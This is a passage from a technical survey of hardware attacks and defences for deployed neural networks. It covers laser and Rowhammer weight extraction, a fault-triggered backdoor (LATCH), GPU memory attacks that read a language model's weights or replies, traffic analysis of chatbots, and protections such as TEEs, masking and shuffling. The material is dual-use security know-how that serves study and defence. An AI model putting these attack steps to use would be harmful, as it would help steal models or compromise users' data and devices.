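Hector and colleagues therefore generated inputs that made the network uncertain. They started with random pictures, kept those whose scores were closest to a chosen uncertain pattern, mixed and altered them, and repeated the process. This needs only queries, so a technique that also works through an API made the fault attack more effective. In simulation, the attack recovered 80% of the weights' top bits with 150 of these inputs and 90% with 1,500.

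These bits alone did not produce a good copy. With the unknown bits filled in at random, the copy was right 26% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the original. The attacker therefore trains it on a small part of the original training data, while keeping each weight within the range that its known bits allow. For example, if the first two bits are 0, the weight must be between 0 and 63. The training minimises

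L + λ × Σ‖θ − θ_mean‖

where L is the ordinary loss, θ stands for a layer's weights, θ_mean for the middle of their allowed ranges, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The sum covers all layers.

The next table shows the results after training on 8% of the data. The last column gives the original network's accuracy on adversarial examples made with the copy, so a low number means a successful attack.

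| Top bits recovered | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the original | Original's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.55% | 44.66% | 34.84% |
| 70% | 54.59% | 61.10% | 12.99% |
| 80% | 69.36% | 77.00% | 5.55% |
| 90% | 75.27% | 85.58% | 1.83% |

An attacker with all the original weights would have reduced the model's accuracy to 0.42%, so the incomplete copy was almost as useful for making adversarial examples.

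Time is the main obstacle, because the attacker needs one inference and one fault for every combination of bit and input. The researchers tried the method with a real laser on the small digit network, whose weights total 4,960 bits. Using 15 inputs, they recovered 90% of the top bits in three hours, at 0.15 seconds per inference, again with a signal from the program to time the laser. The photograph network has 89,440 weights, and testing all their bits with 1,500 inputs would take more than a billion faults, or about five years at the same speed. Testing only the upper four bits of each weight would halve that time.

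*DeepSteal* (2021) introduced this way of training from partial weights, but obtained the bits with Rowhammer. Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends partly on the data in neighbouring rows, which lets an attacker infer that data. With 90% of the top bits, its copy of a ResNet-18 gave the same answer as the original 91.6% of the time and was 89.59% accurate, compared with 93.16% for the original.

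Public models can also supply information that an attack needs. *SNIFF* (2020) recovers exact weights with faults that reverse the sign of intermediate values, but Hector and colleagues note that it works only on the last layer and requires the attacker to know all the others. An attacker could plausibly know them when a developer has retrained only the last layer of a public network. If that layer connects 64 neurons to 10 labels, the attack needs 640 faults.

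### From one device to the fleet

An attacker may need to carry out an expensive laser attack only once. The attacker can then use the recovered weights on an ordinary computer to make adversarial examples that should fool every device with the same weights, including ones the attacker has never been near.

Quantization doesn't necessarily prevent this. REOM's copies calculate with 32-bit numbers, yet their adversarial examples fooled the 8-bit originals. But rounding can cancel a very small change. If a device rounds each pixel value to the nearest hundredth, changing a pixel from 0.500 to 0.504 has no effect, while changing it to 0.506 changes the network's input to 0.51. Coqueret and colleagues think input rounding explains why their examples needed such large changes.

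Differences between products are a greater obstacle. Lee and colleagues expect manufacturers to adapt models to different hardware, for instance by using different image sizes. An adversarial example made for one version may fail on another. The attacker needs a copy of each version, but not of the model on every device, so this variation does not protect a manufacturer that sells a million identical cameras.

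Physical attacks are harder to repeat across a fleet. An attacker can practice on one device to learn where the chip stores its weights or how its scores leak, but must still get close to any other device to measure it or cause faults in it. A Rowhammer attacker can work from a distance, but has to adapt the attack to each machine's memory. Physical attacks therefore threaten a whole fleet mainly when they reveal something the devices share.

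### A backdoor with a hardware trigger

A backdoor's trigger normally has to appear in the input, where a camera may record it and a defender can search for it. In Hommes and colleagues' LATCH attack, a hardware fault instead triggers a backdoor that the attacker planted during training.

Researchers first studied how a fault changes the data in a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They targeted the instructions that copy data in memory and one that multiplies and adds numbers in convolutional layers. A well-timed electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch changed the values in a way they could reproduce. The attacker trains the network to respond to this pattern of changes with a chosen label.

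The pattern can appear in the feature map, the grid of intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. The network then behaves normally on every ordinary input, and the attacker activates the backdoor by causing the fault during an inference. For example, a car's network could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign of the attacker's choice, even though the stop sign itself has not been altered.

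The researchers demonstrated LATCH on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It evaded representative detection methods, which typically look for triggers in the input. Defenders can adapt these methods to look for faults in the feature map, but only by making strong assumptions about which faults the attacker will use.

LATCH also requires the attacker to get the altered model into the product, for example through a compromised supplier, and later to bring fault equipment to the device and use it at the right moment. Someone who controls the supply could instead plant an ordinary backdoor and trigger it with a printed sticker. LATCH is worth the extra effort mainly if the buyer checks models for ordinary backdoors, or if the attacker can reach the device but can't control what its camera sees.

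## Which threats does local deployment remove, and which does the cloud share?

Putting a network on a device gives attackers more ways to reach it, but it also removes some threats. Tsiatsikas and colleagues argue that local inference narrows the attack surface to the device and gives users direct control over the model and their data.

Local processing also limits how much one break-in can expose. A provider that stores a million customers' conversations can lose all of them in a single breach, while someone who steals a phone gets one person's data.

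A local device is also less likely to be shared with strangers. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one computer, where a malicious customer can spy on the others, for instance by timing a shared cache. Isakov and colleagues expect such software side channels to be less successful on edge devices, which usually serve a single user.

These advantages depend on how the product works. A camera that recognises faces locally may still upload its recordings. A phone may have one owner, but it runs apps from dozens of companies, and the owner has little reason to trust all of them. Isakov and colleagues expected devices to run more networks with different privileges, which would make software side channels more useful to attackers again.

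### More ways in, but more harm to whom?

A longer list of possible attacks doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose a cloud service has a million users, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone breaks in and takes everyone's data. That exposes 1,000 people a year on average. If the same people keep their data on their phones instead, and each phone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being broken into each year, an average of 500 people a year are exposed, even though there are far more break-ins.

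These probabilities are invented, and real ones could reverse the result. Malware that exploits a flaw in the phones' operating system could also compromise many of them at once.

The calculation is very different for the company that owns the model, because a single successful theft is enough. If each of a million phones has only a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to someone who extracts the model, the chance that at least one owner does so is

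1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Local deployment can therefore make users safer while making the model much easier to steal. Whether it helps third parties depends on the threat. A passer-by benefits if a camera doesn't send pictures of them to a server, but keeping data in a car doesn't protect a pedestrian if someone has tampered with the network the car uses to recognise pedestrians.

### Cloud models also run on hardware

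An API hides the provider's hardware from customers, but the model still runs on a processor, with its weights in memory. Banerjee and colleagues divide attackers into remote users, people who control the system software (such as a dishonest administrator at a cloud company), people who run their own programs on the same hardware, and people with physical access. The first three are familiar threats in the cloud. Banerjee and colleagues associate physical access mainly with edge devices, but note that a cloud platform's owner may have it too.

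### Flipping bits in a shared graphics card

The bit-flip attacks described earlier targeted a computer's main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. The attack was on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

In the attack scenario, two customers take turns using the same card. One, the attacker, finds a weak bit in their own part of the memory, then releases that part. A popular memory manager immediately reassigns it to the victim's program, which may store a model's weights there. The attacker then repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows until the bit flips.

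The researchers found only eight weak bits in the four memory banks they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model with 16-bit floating-point weights. Flipping the top bit of a weight's exponent can change it from 0.5 to 32,768. The image classifier ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The attacker can't choose which weight to hit, so the researchers made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. Across five models, it took an average of eight attempts to destroy more than 99% of the original accuracy. Two of the four weak bits they tried did almost no damage, because they were in the weight's fraction instead of its exponent.

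The attack works only if the card's error-correcting code (ECC) is switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the card repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, so some operators leave it off. Nvidia responded in July 2025 by pointing out that ECC had stopped the attack, in a notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

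Attacks published in 2026 went further by targeting page tables, which the card uses to find each program's data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped a bit in one of the attacker's own page-table entries so that the entry pointed to another page table. The attacker could then edit that table and gain access to all of the card's memory.

With this access, the researchers read a language model's weights and another program's cryptographic keys. They also changed one instruction in a software library, which reduced five image classifiers to about 0.1% accuracy without altering their weights. They then used errors in Nvidia's driver to take over the whole computer. This worked even with an IOMMU, hardware that limits the card's access to the computer's main memory.

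*GPUBreach* also required ECC to be off, but the researchers found two cloud companies that rented out cards with ECC off by default. They told Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its notice. Google paid them a $600 bounty.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC. Graphics memory has a defence against Rowhammer that tracks busy rows and refreshes their neighbours. Attackers overwhelm it by accessing many decoy rows as well. Earlier attacks accessed the decoys about as often as the rows that caused the damage. *GPUThor* accessed the damaging rows more often than the decoys, and up to 6.6 times as often as the first attack had. The table compares it with four earlier attacks. Two of these, GeForge and GDDRHammer, also took over the computer, but they required the IOMMU to be off.

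| Attack on the RTX A6000 | Bit flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Most serious result | Shown with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the computer | No |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | Took over the computer | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the computer | No |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | Took over the computer | Yes |

With so many bit flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. On the A6000 with ECC on, *GPUThor* caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until the card was reset. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the card is unavailable almost 23% of the time.

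Three flips in one block can be worse, because ECC may correct them wrongly without reporting an error. The researchers found one such case on the A6000 and used it to take over the computer, even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. They showed this only on a machine with a single customer. They could not test ECC on the three other vulnerable models because the cloud provider offered no way to turn it on.

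*GPUThor* caused no bit flips on several other cards, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. It also caused none on the A30, and *GPUHammer* had found none on the A100. Both of those cards use HBM, a different type of memory common in data-centre cards. These results are reassuring for the cards tested, but a better attack could change them. The A6000 also seemed much safer when researchers could cause only 16 flips per gigabyte.

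According to OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, Nvidia's new guidance from August 2026 recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, monitoring memory errors, and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the takeover of the computer, which is hard to reconcile with *GPUThor*'s success against an IOMMU.

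All these attackers need to run their own program on the card. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't do this, so the attacks mainly threaten people who rent shared cards or run untrusted software, including people who run models at home. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the RTX 3060, a consumer card, is also vulnerable, but that nobody had reported a real-world Rowhammer attack.

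### Reading what another program left behind

If a graphics processor fails to erase old data, a malicious program may be able to read it without flipping any bits. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found this flaw in processors from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Groups of circuits in a graphics processor share a small, fast store called local memory. On the affected devices, fewer than ten lines of code were enough for one program to read what another had left there.

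The researchers used the flaw to read a language model's replies on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT:

1. **Identify the model.** The attacker collects leaked pieces of the weights and matches them to a public model. The card leaked about 5.5 megabytes for each of the model's 33 layers, or 181 megabytes per query.
2. **Find the input to the last layer.** This is only 4 kilobytes, so all of it fits in local memory.
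3. **Calculate the reply.** The attacker multiplies this input by the public model's final weights to get the next token, and repeats this for the whole reply.

The recovered text was easy to understand despite some missing, repeated or wrong words. However, the attack works only if the attacker can get the weights of the victim's model. The researchers also replaced one of the victim's calculation routines with a more conventional one to simplify the demonstration.

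This flaw affected personal devices at least as much as the cloud. The researchers found it on an iPhone 12 Pro, a MacBook Air and two Android phones, among others. On phones, a malicious app could not listen from the background, so it had to run beside the victim's app or quickly take its place on the screen. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought many cloud services were probably safe, because providers rarely share a graphics processor between customers, or divide it physically when they do, but they could not confirm this. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, cites the researchers' view that the flaw may affect machine learning in embedded devices and data centres.

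Nvidia and Arm said their products were unaffected. By early 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, and Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices, but the MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable. AMD began releasing a protective mode in May 2024, with updates for more products in 2025. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, this mode prevents programs from sharing the processor at the same time and clears data between them. It can reduce performance, so it stays off unless an administrator enables it.

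### Guessing a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic

Cloud chatbots also expose users to anyone who can watch their internet connection. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the messages. Many chatbots send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so the size and timing reflect the lengths of the pieces and the pauses between them.

Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, uses these patterns to infer what a conversation is about. The attacker collects encrypted replies on a chosen topic, trains a classifier to distinguish them from other replies, and applies it to the victim's traffic. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could do this. The attack reveals a likely topic, not the text. Providers can make the attack harder by adding random padding or sending several tokens at a time.

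A chatbot that runs entirely on the user's device produces no such traffic. An attacker might still learn something, such as the length of a reply, from the device's electromagnetic emissions, but would have to be near each victim.

### Comparing the three arrangements

Whether an attack is API-based or implementation-based depends on how it works, not on whether the model runs in the cloud or on an edge device. Altering a road sign is an API-based attack on an edge device, because it can fool a car's camera without any access to the car's hardware. *GPUHammer* is an implementation-based attack that works in the cloud, without the attacker going near the machine.

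The table separates cloud deployments where customers can only send inputs to the model from those where they can run their own programs on the same hardware as the model.

| Threat | API service on dedicated hardware | Shared cloud hardware | On-device deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Possible, but the provider can watch for them | Same, if the model has an API | Possible, and the attacker can practise in private |
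| Copying the model through queries | Possible, within the provider's limits | Same, if the model has an API | Possible, usually without limits |
| Reading the weights | Requires a break-in or an insider | Another customer may also manage it if isolation fails | The device's holder can try repeatedly |
| Measuring emissions or using a laser | Requires access to the data centre | Requires access to the data centre | Open to the holder, and sometimes to people nearby |
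| Rowhammer | Requires a way to run code on the server | Shown on some graphics cards | Requires a malicious program on a vulnerable device |
| Leftover data in graphics processors | Requires a way to run code on the server | Depends on how the provider separates customers | Shown on some phones and computers |
| Theft of stored inputs | One breach can expose many users | One breach can expose many users | Usually one device at a time |
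| Analysis of network traffic | Possible | Possible | Not possible if the device sends nothing |

Some products combine local and cloud deployment, for example by answering simple questions on the phone and sending harder ones to a server. Their makers have to protect both the model on the phone and the data sent to the server.

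## Which protections work on a device, and what do they cost?

An attacker can copy a device's weights from storage, read them in working memory, or infer them while the chip uses them in calculations. Most protections guard against only one of these attacks, and the stronger ones often slow the network down or need a larger chip.

### Locking the storage

Many chips come with secure boot and readout protection, neither of which adds to the network's calculations. For secure boot, the manufacturer burns a public key into the chip, and the chip uses this key to check the firmware's digital signature every time it starts. This stops an attacker from permanently installing an altered network.

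According to Huckelberry and colleagues, the highest level of readout protection on STMicroelectronics chips blocks the debug port from accessing both flash and working memory but still allows updates. An "execute-only" setting lets the processor run code that nothing can read as data. This protects the program but not the network's weights, which are normally loaded as data.

Manufacturers do not always use these settings. Huckelberry and colleagues cite researchers who attacked three Amazon products and devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus through exposed interfaces. Scraping the debug port off the circuit board helps little because an attacker can put it back. Some devices store data on eMMC flash chips, which an attacker can read with an SD card reader, so manufacturers need to encrypt the files.

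Encrypting the stored file adds little overhead if the device decrypts it only once, when loading the model, but it leaves the weights exposed in working memory. Giving each device its own key does not solve this, because every device in the fleet decrypts the same weights. An attacker may also be able to bypass secure boot by inducing a fault that corrupts an instruction.

Keeping the weights encrypted in working memory would close part of this gap, but Huckelberry and colleagues consider it too demanding for microcontrollers, which would have to encrypt and decrypt constantly. TrustZone, the TEE on many Arm processors, is missing from the smallest ones (the Cortex-M0 and M0+) and does not encrypt its memory on the others.

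### Running the whole model in a TEE

A TEE can hide the weights even from someone with administrator rights, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *TEESlice* that running a whole network inside one can make it up to 50 times slower. The TEE on their test computer, Intel's SGX, had about 93 megabytes of usable memory and no access to the graphics card.

Some server GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE. In June 2024, the H100 cost about $30,000, while the consumer RTX 4090, which has no TEE, cost less than $2,000.

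Even a perfect trusted execution environment (TEE) has to return the model's outputs. The device's owner can still train a substitute model on those outputs, usually without the query limits that an API provider can set.

### Splitting the model

To avoid most of the slowdown, designers run only part of the network in the TEE:

1. **Train the network.** The company usually starts from a public model and trains it further on private data.
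2. **Choose what to hide.** Some designs hide the first layers, some the last, and others the largest weights.
3. **Divide the model.** The hidden part goes into the TEE, and the rest goes to the ordinary GPU, where the device's owner can read it.
4. **Run both parts.** The TEE and the GPU pass intermediate results to each other until the network produces its answer.

Li and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who also had the public model. The attacker copies the exposed layers from the GPU and uses the public model's layers as a first guess for the hidden ones. The attacker then trains this copy on the device's answers to fewer inputs than 1% of the original training set.

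The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was in the TEE. With no protection, they were 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest design barely reduced their accuracy. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), an earlier version of this work, had already proposed a different way of dividing the model.

Hiding more layers in the TEE protects the model better, but soon removes the benefit of splitting it. Four of the designs had to run an average of 82% to 97% of the computation inside the TEE to protect the model as well as running all of it there would. The share needed was also hard to predict. For one small network, hiding the last layers well enough required running 39% of the computation in the TEE on one dataset and 100% on another.

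These designs fail because private training changes weights throughout the network, including the exposed ones. TEESlice therefore divides the model before training. It leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU and adds small private layers, called slices, which are the only part trained on the private data. The training program repeatedly removes the least important slices, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices run in the TEE, along with non-linear functions such as ReLU.

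The attacker could still work out a slice's weights by collecting enough of its inputs and outputs. To prevent this, the TEE adds a random number to each value before sending it to the GPU. Suppose the GPU has to multiply a secret value of 5 by a public weight of 3. The TEE adds 7 and sends 12, and the GPU returns 36. The TEE subtracts 3 × 7 = 21, which it calculated in advance, and gets 15. (The real scheme uses remainders after division by a large prime.)

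The GPU could also return false results, so the TEE checks them. For an input *h*, a weight matrix W and a claimed result *y*, it picks a random vector *s* and tests whether

y · s = h · (Ws)

The TEE calculates Ws in advance, so this takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

The next table shows how many images per second each arrangement processed on a desktop computer. The TEESlice versions were trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Li and colleagues say a real-time service needs to process at least 30 images per second.

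| Network | Whole model in the TEE | TEESlice with a GPU | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 44.7 | 495.3 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 63.8 | 288.6 |
| ResNet34 | 3.7 | 58.2 | 101.5 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 72.8 | 103.1 |
| VGG19 | 1.3 | 71.2 | 83.6 |

On average, only 3.44% of the computation had to run in the TEE, and the slices needed at most 64 megabytes of its memory. Copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.32 times as accurate as those stolen from a model run entirely in the TEE, compared with 3.85 times for the best earlier design. The GPU accounted for less than 3% of the running time, so a faster GPU would barely reduce it. Most of the time was spent running the slices, computing the non-linear functions and moving data between the GPU and the TEE.

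Language models are harder to split because they multiply pairs of intermediate values that both depend on the input, so the TEE cannot calculate the correction in advance. Li and colleagues suggest replacing some of these steps with simpler ones, although replacing all of them would greatly reduce accuracy. They tested TEESlice on image-recognition transformers and on BART, a language model far smaller than those behind current chatbots. Stolen copies of BART were right 55.5% of the time with TEESlice, 56.1% with a full TEE and 81.5% with no protection.

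### Disguising the weights

Obfuscation schemes, which give the GPU disguised weights, are cheap, but Zhou and colleagues were not the first to break them. A 2025 paper, *Game of Arrows*, had exploited the same weakness in five common schemes, which change the size of each column of weights but not its direction (the proportions between its numbers). Its researchers proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, that disguises each column *w* as

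p × w + q × v

The numbers *p* and *q* differ for each column, but all columns share the same secret vector *v*. The correction therefore takes little computation, because the TEE has to multiply the input by only one vector.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that sharing *v* also makes the scheme breakable. Suppose *v* affects only the third number in each column. A column (1, 2, 1) might become (2, 4, 7). An attacker who notices that all the columns were shifted in the same direction can ignore the third number. The remaining pair, (2, 4), points the same way as the original (1, 2), so the attacker can match it to the public model again.

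Their attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests without querying the model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as a well-known cryptographic problem. Liu and colleagues showed that the designers had rewritten ArrowCloak to look like that problem, but had not proved that anyone who broke ArrowCloak could also solve it.

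Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but requires more computation in the TEE. The attacker's copy of a language classifier agreed with the original 95.5% of the time with 64 vectors and 48.1% of the time with 512. The attacker could still match almost every column.

Zhou and colleagues propose mixing rows as well as columns. This reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to about what an attacker could achieve from queries alone. They tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new scheme, and do not claim it resists every attack.

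### Tapping the memory of a TEE

Li and colleagues left physical attacks on the TEE out of their tests, arguing that such attacks might cost attackers more than they would gain. Attacks published in 2025 make that harder to assume. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a circuit placed between a server's processor and its memory to intercept the data travelling between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail interposer cost less than $1,000.

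Server TEEs encrypt this data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the attack of that name, explains that someone who records enough traffic can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into the original values. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 and to newer TEEs from Intel and AMD.

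TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, which a processor uses to prove to a remote computer that its TEE is genuine. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, so a company that checks for a TEE before sending its weights might send them to a machine where the attacker can read them. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to defeat the check on Nvidia's GPU TEEs.

Intel and AMD say attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix for TEE.fail.

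The researchers attacked servers, but a phone's owner has just as much time alone with the hardware, and would not need a dictionary to read TrustZone's memory because it is unencrypted. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that putting the memory in the same package as the processor makes the wires between them much harder to reach.

### Masking the calculation

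Unlike these protections, masking stops the chip's power use from depending on the weights. It does this by splitting each secret number into random shares. Suppose a weight is 5, and the chip keeps only remainders after division by 256. If the chip randomly picks 200 as the first share, the second share is 61, because 200 + 61 = 261, which leaves a remainder of 5.

To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each share separately and gets 600 and 183. It keeps only remainders after dividing by 256, so 600 becomes 88. The sum of 88 and 183 is 271, which becomes 15, the correct answer. At the next inference the shares might be 17 and 244. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so measuring just one reveals nothing about the weight.

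The chip can do additions and multiplications by a known input on each share separately, but not ReLU. In an 8-bit signed number, values from 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers, so 183 means −73. If the chip applied ReLU to each share, it would keep 88 and turn 183 into 0, and the shares would add up to 88 instead of 15. The chip has to find the sign of the sum without adding the shares together.

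Designers usually do this by converting the shares to Boolean masking, a second form that combines them bit by bit. This makes signs easier to handle but addition harder, so the chip may have to convert between the two forms at every layer. Some designs use Boolean masking throughout, which requires more complicated adders.

*MaskedNet* (2019), the first neural-network hardware designed to resist power analysis, masked the additions, the activation function and the final choice of the highest score. The table shows the overhead of several masked designs relative to unprotected ones. The figures come from *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025), *BlackJack* (2023), Lee and colleagues, and *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*.

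| Masked design | Cost relative to the unprotected version |
|---|---|
| Adders and ReLU in hardware | 2 times the running time, 2.7 times the logic |
| A whole network in hardware | 3.5 times the running time, 5.9 times the chip area |
| A network in hardware, with shuffling | 4.7 times the logic, 6.6 times the registers |
| A processor modified to mask networks | 2 times the running time |
| A general-purpose processor | 141 times the running time |
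| Three shares for every multiplication and addition | 37.9 times the energy |
| Three shares, with weights limited to powers of two | 5.5 times the energy, 1.64 times the chip area |

Limiting the weights to powers of two helps because the chip can then multiply by shifting bits, which is easy to mask. This limit hardly affected accuracy in networks that detect irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but those networks are much simpler than large image classifiers.

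An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares. Adding shares makes this harder, but the overhead of masking grows with the square of the number of shares, according to *Double Strike* (2026). Real circuits can also leak information in ways the theory leaves out. Puškáč and colleagues mention a masked design that other researchers broke using leakage caused by heat.

Huckelberry and colleagues think masking is unlikely to suit microcontrollers because it can take more than seven times as many processor cycles and eleven times as much working memory. They suggest instead using voltage regulators that disguise the power signal, which use fewer resources. In one test on encryption, randomly varying the voltage defeated an attacker with 200,000 traces, but few ordinary microcontrollers offer this.

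### Shuffling the calculation

A side-channel attacker needs to know when the chip uses each weight. Shuffling hides this by changing the order of the multiplications at every inference. In a neuron with 100 inputs, a given weight comes first once in every 100 inferences on average. The attacker can compensate by recording more traces, but for a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons, researchers estimated that a successful attack would need about 47 million traces.

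That estimate assumed the attacker could not see the shuffled order. The usual shuffling program divides random numbers and uses the remainders to decide which items to swap. *BlackJack* showed that the chip's power use during the division reveals these numbers, so an attacker can put the pieces of each trace back in order.

Puškáč and colleagues repaired the program by masking the remainders. The repaired version took 4% longer than the original shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for a layer of 1,000. It also needs two extra lists as long as the largest layer. It resisted correlation analysis on a small network running on a Cortex-M4.

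*BlackJack* instead shuffles with a dedicated circuit, which adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the area of a small Arm chip. This is far less overhead than masking adds, but a manufacturer has to include the circuit when designing the chip.

Researchers have broken other low-overhead defences. *MACPruning* (2025) randomly skips some of the input pixels so that the attacker's traces no longer line up, but *Double Strike* broke it the following year. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could still recognise activation functions by their timing despite random delays. They rewrote five common functions so that each takes exactly 108 processor cycles for every input. This hides which function the network uses, but not the weights.

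### Protecting chips already on the market

Many side-channel defences need new circuits or control over individual instructions, so a company can't add them to an accelerator it buys ready-made. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues propose a defence for one such accelerator, Google's Edge TPU, from which they had earlier extracted network architectures.

One protection is to train several versions of each layer and choose one at random for every inference. Training also picks versions at random, so that any combination works, and rewards differences between the versions' weights. Ten layers with two versions each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks.

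The Edge TPU has no "if" instruction, so it selects a version by multiplication. To choose the second of the versions X, Y and Z, it calculates 0 × X + 1 × Y + 0 × Z. In convolutional layers, the weights must stay fixed, so the chip runs every version in random order and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Running every version is the main reason the defence slows image networks down.

Kurian and colleagues measured leakage by comparing traces recorded with one fixed input and traces recorded with random inputs:

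t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of traces in each group. A score above 4.5 means the two groups are distinguishable, so the chip leaks. Switching between versions increases the variance and lowers the score.

In a digit-recognition network with two versions of each layer, the peak score fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. The first layer's signal depends heavily on the input, which this defence does not hide.

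For EfficientNet, the defense covered only the two layers that *BarraCUDA* had attacked, using three versions of each. One inference took 62 milliseconds instead of 19.5, training took 2.7 times as long, and the model file grew by 4%. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Eight very different versions brought the *t*-scores for most of the digit network's second layer below 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above. The first layer still reached 42. This test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, which alone would reduce the scores by a factor of about 2.2, because *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces. The scores measure how easy leakage is to detect, not how many traces an attacker needs to recover a weight. Versions of different layers work in any combination, so an attacker would need only one version of each layer to build a working copy.

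### Detecting faults

A device can detect many altered weights with a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s in each weight even. The weight 5, or 00000101, has two 1s. If an attacker flips the top bit, the weight has three, an odd number, so the device detects the change. Lee and colleagues describe a design that uses each weight's lowest bit as the parity bit, so it needs no extra memory and hardly affects accuracy.

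An attacker can defeat a parity check on a weight by flipping two of its bits. Encrypting the weights together with their parity bits makes a successful forgery less likely. Checking the stored file at startup would not detect the attack by Dumont and colleagues, whose laser changed weights only as the processor read them.

Some microcontrollers have error-correcting memory and sensors that detect changes in the supply voltage. A device can also run the network twice and compare the answers, but this roughly doubles the computation and misses a fault that the attacker can repeat exactly. Huckelberry and colleagues class redundant computation as resource-intensive for microcontrollers.

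Lee and colleagues also describe a detector that takes up 5.9% of the chip's area. A small circuit beside the network repeatedly encrypts and decrypts a number and checks that the original comes back. A glitch that disturbs the whole chip will almost certainly disturb this calculation too. In tests, the detector caught all 3 million clock glitches and all 100,000 electromagnetic ones. It would miss a laser aimed precisely at the weights. If the device stops whenever it detects a fault, an attacker can shut it down by causing faults.

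### Where defences are missing

Researchers have concentrated on protecting the model's owner. In Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review of on-device inference, about half of the defence papers deal with theft of the model or other intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. None of the defence papers deals with adversarial attacks.

The sample has only 71 papers, from 2019 to 2025, so a few more could noticeably change these shares. It also leaves out research that does not focus on devices, such as general machine learning work on adversarial training. This training happens before the model reaches the device, so it adds no work to each inference. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list it among the defences light enough for microcontrollers.

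## How should a risk analysis rate attacks on a deployed device?

A company that ships a network inside a camera can't defend it equally well against every attack, so it has to judge which attacks matter most. Evaluators of bank cards and electronic passports make part of this judgement by scoring how much effort an attack needs. The score is called attack potential, and a higher score means a harder attack.

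### How evaluators score effort

The concept of attack potential comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, which the EU uses in its certification scheme, EUCC. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the rules for chips in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025).

The notice on the February 2025 text, which describes it as a draft that is not yet binding, is out of date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added this version to the documents that evaluators must apply for certifications started on or after 29 December 2025, when the regulation entered into force. Evaluations already under way can keep using the earlier version. The document's web page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text dated 16 December 2025.

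An evaluator scores an attack in two parts. Identification means working out the attack, demonstrating it once and writing instructions. Exploitation means repeating it on another unit, and the evaluator assumes that a different person does this by following the instructions. The February text gives these points for the six factors:

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
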